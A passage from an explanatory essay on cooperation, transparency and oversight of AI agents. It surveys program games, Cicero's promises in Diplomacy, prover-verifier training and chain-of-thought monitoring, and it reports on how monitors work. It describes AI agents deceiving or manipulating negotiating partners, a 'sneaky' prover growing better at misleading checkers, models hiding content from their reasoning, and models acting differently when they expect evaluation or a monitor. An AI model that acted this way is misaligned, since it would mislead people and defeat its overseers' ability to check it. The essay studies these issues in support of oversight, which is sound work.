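In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 study, warns that drivers could do the same, and that self-driving cars will cause jams on side roads if nobody lets them join the traffic. The experimental support for this is indirect, because participants in the chicken game risked at most two dollars, whereas a pedestrian who misjudges a car risks serious injury.

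A conditional rule is harder to use here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program can answer defection with defection, because a car cannot punish a pedestrian by failing to brake. Any penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as traffic law. Karpus and colleagues call for better policies as well as smarter machines.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can now write and read strategic programs, so researchers can test program games in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per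 cent when random strings replaced every name in the code.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than them. The agents told to play fair lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds, because they often wrote defences against the code they had read.

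The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the fair or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always won.

It is unclear how much of this depended on readable code. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first set of rounds. Later programs relied more on how the opponent had played, and in the prisoner's dilemma many became simple variants of tit for tat, which works without reading code.

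In the 2026 work by Duclaux and colleagues, language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof that establish how the programs behave against each other. This suggests that models can do the reasoning that proof-based cooperation requires. The researchers expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among advanced language models too, but their experiments used only short programs. A language model's decision rule lies in a huge neural network, which nobody can yet read as they would a short program. The model's written reasoning gives a partial view of that rule (see "Language-model agents: stated plans, visible reasoning and private information").

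### Rules that still hold after someone reads them

The prisoner's dilemma shows which rules an agent can safely publish. In the table, a self-interested opponent reads the rule and then picks the best reply.

| Published rule | Reader's best reply | Reader gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 3 | −1 |
| Cooperate unless proof of defection | Submit DUPOC | 3 | −1 |
| Cooperate only with an exact copy | Submit the copy | 2 | 2 |
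| Usually simulate the opponent and copy it | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect unless proof of cooperation | Cooperate provably | 2 | 2 |

The first two rules show good intentions but invite exploitation, while the other three make cooperation the reader's best choice. The AI in the trust game was in the same position as an agent following the first rule, because it had already cooperated and could not respond to the second player's choice. None of the experiments with people let them read a conditional rule before choosing, so only proofs and simulations support the lower rows so far.

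Even the safest rule in the table works only if the program that runs is the one the reader saw. Suppose the owner publishes DUPOC, waits for the reader to submit a cooperative program, and then switches to one that always defects. The owner gets 3 and the reader −1. A reader who expects the switch will defect from the start. Tennenholtz's design prevents the switch because the computer that lets each program read the other also runs them both. Without such a computer, a contract or a trusted third party would have to ensure that the published program is the one that runs.

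Fixing a rule in place can cause problems, because owners sometimes have good reasons to change their programs. If two companies relied on exact matching, cooperation would end as soon as one of them corrected a spelling mistake in its code. Two DUPOC-like programs could keep cooperating after the correction, as long as each could still prove that the other would cooperate.

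## Language-model agents: stated plans, visible reasoning and private information

A language model's decision rule is harder to read than a short program's, but the model can state its intentions in words. An observer has up to three kinds of evidence: what the agent tells others, the reasoning it writes while it works, and what it does. On the five-by-five grid, an agent might tell a guard that it is going to the right corner, write in its notes that it wants the left one, and take a first step up, which is consistent with either destination.

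Written reasoning can be better evidence than a free statement, because the agent may need the text to get its task done.

### Promises in a game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players play European powers before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate before each turn, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the game with people and negotiates in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

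Cicero first chose its moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit them. If Cicero was playing France and planned to send a fleet to Portugal, the language model received that move as an input, so the message reflected the plan. Messages were therefore normally true when sent, but Cicero could still break a promise. If it later changed its plan and sent no correction, its partner would be left with a false belief.

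In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's honesty and cooperation in 24 games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, marked their own lies and flagged messages they thought were lies. A program translated messages into moves. It counted a promise as broken if the sender's final orders did not include the promised move, and a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient ordered a suggested move they had not planned before the talks.

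| | Cicero to human | Human to Cicero | Human to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Sender admitted a lie | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Program found a broken promise | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

The admitted lies are shown here as a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues divided each count of lies by the total number of messages people sent, which makes the gap look larger because people wrote to Cicero more often.

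People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although the program found that Cicero broke fewer promises. They knew from the start that a bot was playing, and they got better at identifying it as each game went on. Their suspicions were poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 human messages that other people took for lies, the senders said only five were lies. The count of broken promises is also rough, since about half of the cases the program flagged were false alarms and it missed vaguer commitments, such as an agreement to be allies.

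A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. Negotiation seems to have contributed little. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. A program can therefore tie its messages to its plans and still win, but these results don't show that honest negotiation helped Cicero win.

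### Training text that people can check

A reader of a language model's argument often has only the text to go on, whereas in Diplomacy the final orders show whether a promise was kept. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a reader could check. They use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct, rather than how easily an observer can infer a goal.

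Training uses a large language model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score how convincing they are. The prover receives one of two roles at random. It should write a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role, and in both cases the solution should convince the verifier.

In each round, the researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover by trial and error. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the batch's average score is subtracted from each solution's score. If a solution scores 0.6 above average, the reward in the helpful role is 0.6 if the solution is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed.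 In either role, the reward for a solution that scores below average is −1, whether or not it is correct.

That last rule puts being convincing ahead of playing the assigned role. A reward that put the role first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it led the two roles to develop different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. The round ends once the sneaky prover's wrong answers are as convincing to the verifier as the helpful prover's right ones. Those wrong answers then become training examples for the next verifier.

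The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a model trained only for correct answers became more accurate, its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When the researchers used the prover-verifier game instead, the contractors judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately from one round to the next. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's, and the model solved many more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

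The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left solutions hard for people to follow.

The same training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving. Its mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for an agent's intentions while it is still deciding what to do. A solution can also be easy to check without revealing how or why the model arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could reason in one text and write its proof in another, which might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training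 for legibility, but the proof would then reveal even less about the reasoning behind it.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues proposed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

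A model's written reasoning is informative about its intentions when the model must write it down to complete the task and has little control over what it contains. A model that can complete the task without writing out its reasoning may never state its intention. If it can also control what it leaves out, the reasoning it does write is a message to the observer, like its other output.

Earlier evidence was fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their written reasoning even when they knew someone was monitoring it.

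Both conditions have since weakened. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the UK's AI Security Institute found when it tested new models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

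凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports the institute's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For previously tested models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. In simulated tests, recent models more often escaped detection by a monitor that saw only their actions, but the monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

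A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it expects an observer. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Good behaviour in such a test is then weaker evidence of how the model would act unobserved, as with programs that can tell a test from real use.

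OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how development affects two abilities: working without written reasoning and controlling what that reasoning contains. Models can do more without written reasoning when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, predicts text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence linking better text prediction to the ability to work without written reasoning,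 and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

Better text prediction is a main aim of initial training, so developers cannot protect visible reasoning just by avoiding some unusual technique.

Even a model that has to write down its reasoning may leave out what an observer wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from why it gave an answer. On the grid, an agent might need to write "up four, then left two" to keep track of its route. The text would reveal the route and the goal, but not whether the agent went up first by chance or to keep the guard uncertain.

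Developers may be able to restore some of the lost openness through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output. Strouse and colleagues similarly rewarded agents for actions that carried information about their goals. Bakker and Anwar's method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three.

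Mutual information alone does not guarantee readable reasoning, since a private code can carry as much information as plain English. The improvement in monitoring suggests that the reasoning stayed readable in these tests, but they do not show whether it would stay readable in a much more capable model under much heavier training.

Most people who deal with an agent cannot read its reasoning, which is often visible only to the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what developers showed their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered full, summarised and hidden versions, and hid the reasoning by default for some of its newest models.

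### Telling a partner enough to agree

Hidden reasoning can be useful when an agent bargains or makes appointments for someone. The agent has to tell the other side enough to reach an agreement, but its user may be worse off if it reveals their spending limit, their deadline or why they are busy one afternoon.

Some disclosure is unavoidable. Suppose an agent is buying a used bicycle and the seller thinks its limit is equally likely to be 600, 700, 800 or 900 dollars, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the agent will accept any price within its limit, its response to an offer of 750 removes 1 bit, because accepting rules out 600 and 700, and refusing rules out 800 and 900. But if the agent announced a limit of 900 at the start, it would remove both bits, and the seller could ask for 900.

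*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 200 negotiations of this kind, each with three to seven agents. In one, officials and companies must agree on how to add at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy to a power grid for no more than $500 million. One official privately knows that a new project will soon raise demand, and another participant could use the resulting urgency to get better terms. Agents could write to one another or to the whole group, and had ten rounds to find a proposal that everyone accepted.

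In one version, agents had to work out which facts were sensitive, while in the other their instructions listed the secrets and the penalties for revealing them. GPT-5 then judged from each conversation which secrets a reader could infer, including from hints. The last two columns come from the first version.

| Model | Secrets leaked, no instructions | Secrets leaked, explicit instructions | Negotiations that reached agreement | Agents that used manipulation |
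|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% | close to 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% | 87.8% |

Telling agents exactly what to protect reduced leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. Under explicit instructions, GPT-4 fully revealed 8 per cent of the secrets it was given and partly revealed another 48 per cent. The difference may not matter much to a user, because a seller who hears that the buyer "needs something by Friday" can raise the price without knowing the reason for the deadline.

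Juneja and colleagues also scored the latest proposal in each negotiation by how many of its requirements it met, whether or not everyone had accepted it. Scores tended to be higher where agents had leaked more, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and getting the task done. GPT-5 was an exception, as it leaked least and generally scored highest. Better negotiators may reach good terms while giving less away. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, barely bargained and still leaked about as much as Claude.

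The low rates of agreement are hard to interpret. Some of the failures may reflect the tasks rather than the models, because the researchers made sure that every task had a solution but not that agents could find it without revealing their secrets. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations as well as those of the other models. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current agents.

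An earlier paper with almost the same title, *MAGPIE: A dataset for Multi-AGent contextual PrIvacy Evaluation* (2025), gives a more ordinary example. A team leader's agent asks another agent for computing time. To help its user, it strengthens its case by revealing private information about staffing problems that could lead to complaints from employees.

In *PAC-BENCH* (2026), agents with private memories had to reach shared goals under explicit privacy rules, such as not revealing another company's meeting schedule, and these rules substantially impaired their collaboration. *CalBench* (2026) tests the same trade-off between coordination and privacy, and *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that bargain for their owners within privacy and consent limits.

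### Withholding, misleading and lying

An agent can protect a secret by withholding information, misleading or lying, and each affects the other side differently. Suppose a guard asks the agent on the grid where it is going, and the true goal is the left corner. The agent withholds information if it replies that it would rather not say. It misleads if it replies, truthfully, that its last two deliveries went to the right corner, hoping that the guard will draw the wrong conclusion. It lies if it says it is going to the right corner.

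As with concealment by movement, withholding information works against an informed observer only if the agent responds the same way whichever goal it has. If a buyer's agent states its spending limit when the limit is low but stays silent when it is high, the silence reveals that the limit is high. To keep a secret honestly, an agent therefore has to decline some questions even when the answers would do no harm.

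The guard can defend itself against a misleading truth by asking a direct question, which an agent that never lies must answer truthfully or decline. This defence fails if the agent is willing to lie. A guard who knows that the agent sometimes lies also has reason to doubt its other statements, even when the agent urgently needs to be believed. If the agent sometimes declines to answer but never lies, its statements remain fully informative.

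Rules against lying cover only some forms of deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some of the best Diplomacy players deceive others without saying anything untrue. In the negotiations studied by Juneja and colleagues, lies were less common than manipulation, which they defined as trying to influence others by deceptive or indirect means. Training an agent only to avoid false statements could therefore leave most of this behaviour in place. A stricter rule would allow an agent to leave the other side uncertain but forbid it from trying to make them believe something false. This rule is harder to enforce because it depends on the agent's intent, which its messages alone may not show.

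A broken promise is hard to place in any of these categories, because the sender may have lied, made a mistake or changed its plan for a good reason. An agent that changes its plan can avoid misleading its partner by saying that the plan has changed, even if it does not reveal the new one.

### Private from the other side, open to its overseers

Users have good reason to want an agent that keeps secrets when it bargains for them, but trends in monitoring give everyone else reason to want one that does not. These demands are compatible if they concern different observers. The agent can withhold its user's limits from the seller while showing its reasoning, messages and actions to the user and to whoever is responsible for overseeing it. Planners that serve a friend and a rival at once need the two to see or know different things, and that condition is already met here because the seller receives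 only the messages. In Juneja and colleagues' simulation, the agents likewise kept private notes about one another, while the researchers had a complete log.

The user needs this access to check that the agent is acting on their behalf. Overseers need it because a user may not object to what the agent does, for instance if it fixes prices with a competitor's agent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that overseers may have to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. After several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argued that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because that would undermine accountability.

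One objection is that the overseer's access to private information is itself a security risk. If the buyer's and the seller's agents both run on one company's models, that company could read both sides' price limits, and so could a thief who broke into its records. Allowing access only when a monitor raises an alarm, and recording every access, would reduce this risk but slow down oversight. Users with very sensitive secrets might reasonably prefer an agent that runs on their own computer, where no outside overseer can see it.

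Another objection is that training an agent to hide facts from a seller might also make it better at hiding them from an overseer. Juneja and colleagues judged leaks from the conversations alone, so their results do not show whether agents that kept secrets well were less open in their private notes. Until someone tests this, developers have reason to penalise leaks only in the messages an agent sends, not in its reasoning. An agent that learned to keep a spending limit out of its reasoning would be learning to control what its reasoning reveals, which would make that reasoning unreliable as evidence.

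The arrangement also depends on the reasoning showing what the agent intends, which is becoming less certain. Overseers can still compare what an agent promised with what it did, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did in the board game Diplomacy, without relying on its reasoning. But that comparison comes too late to prevent the first broken promise. Someone would also have to review each alarm, since about half were false even in a game with a fixed list of moves.
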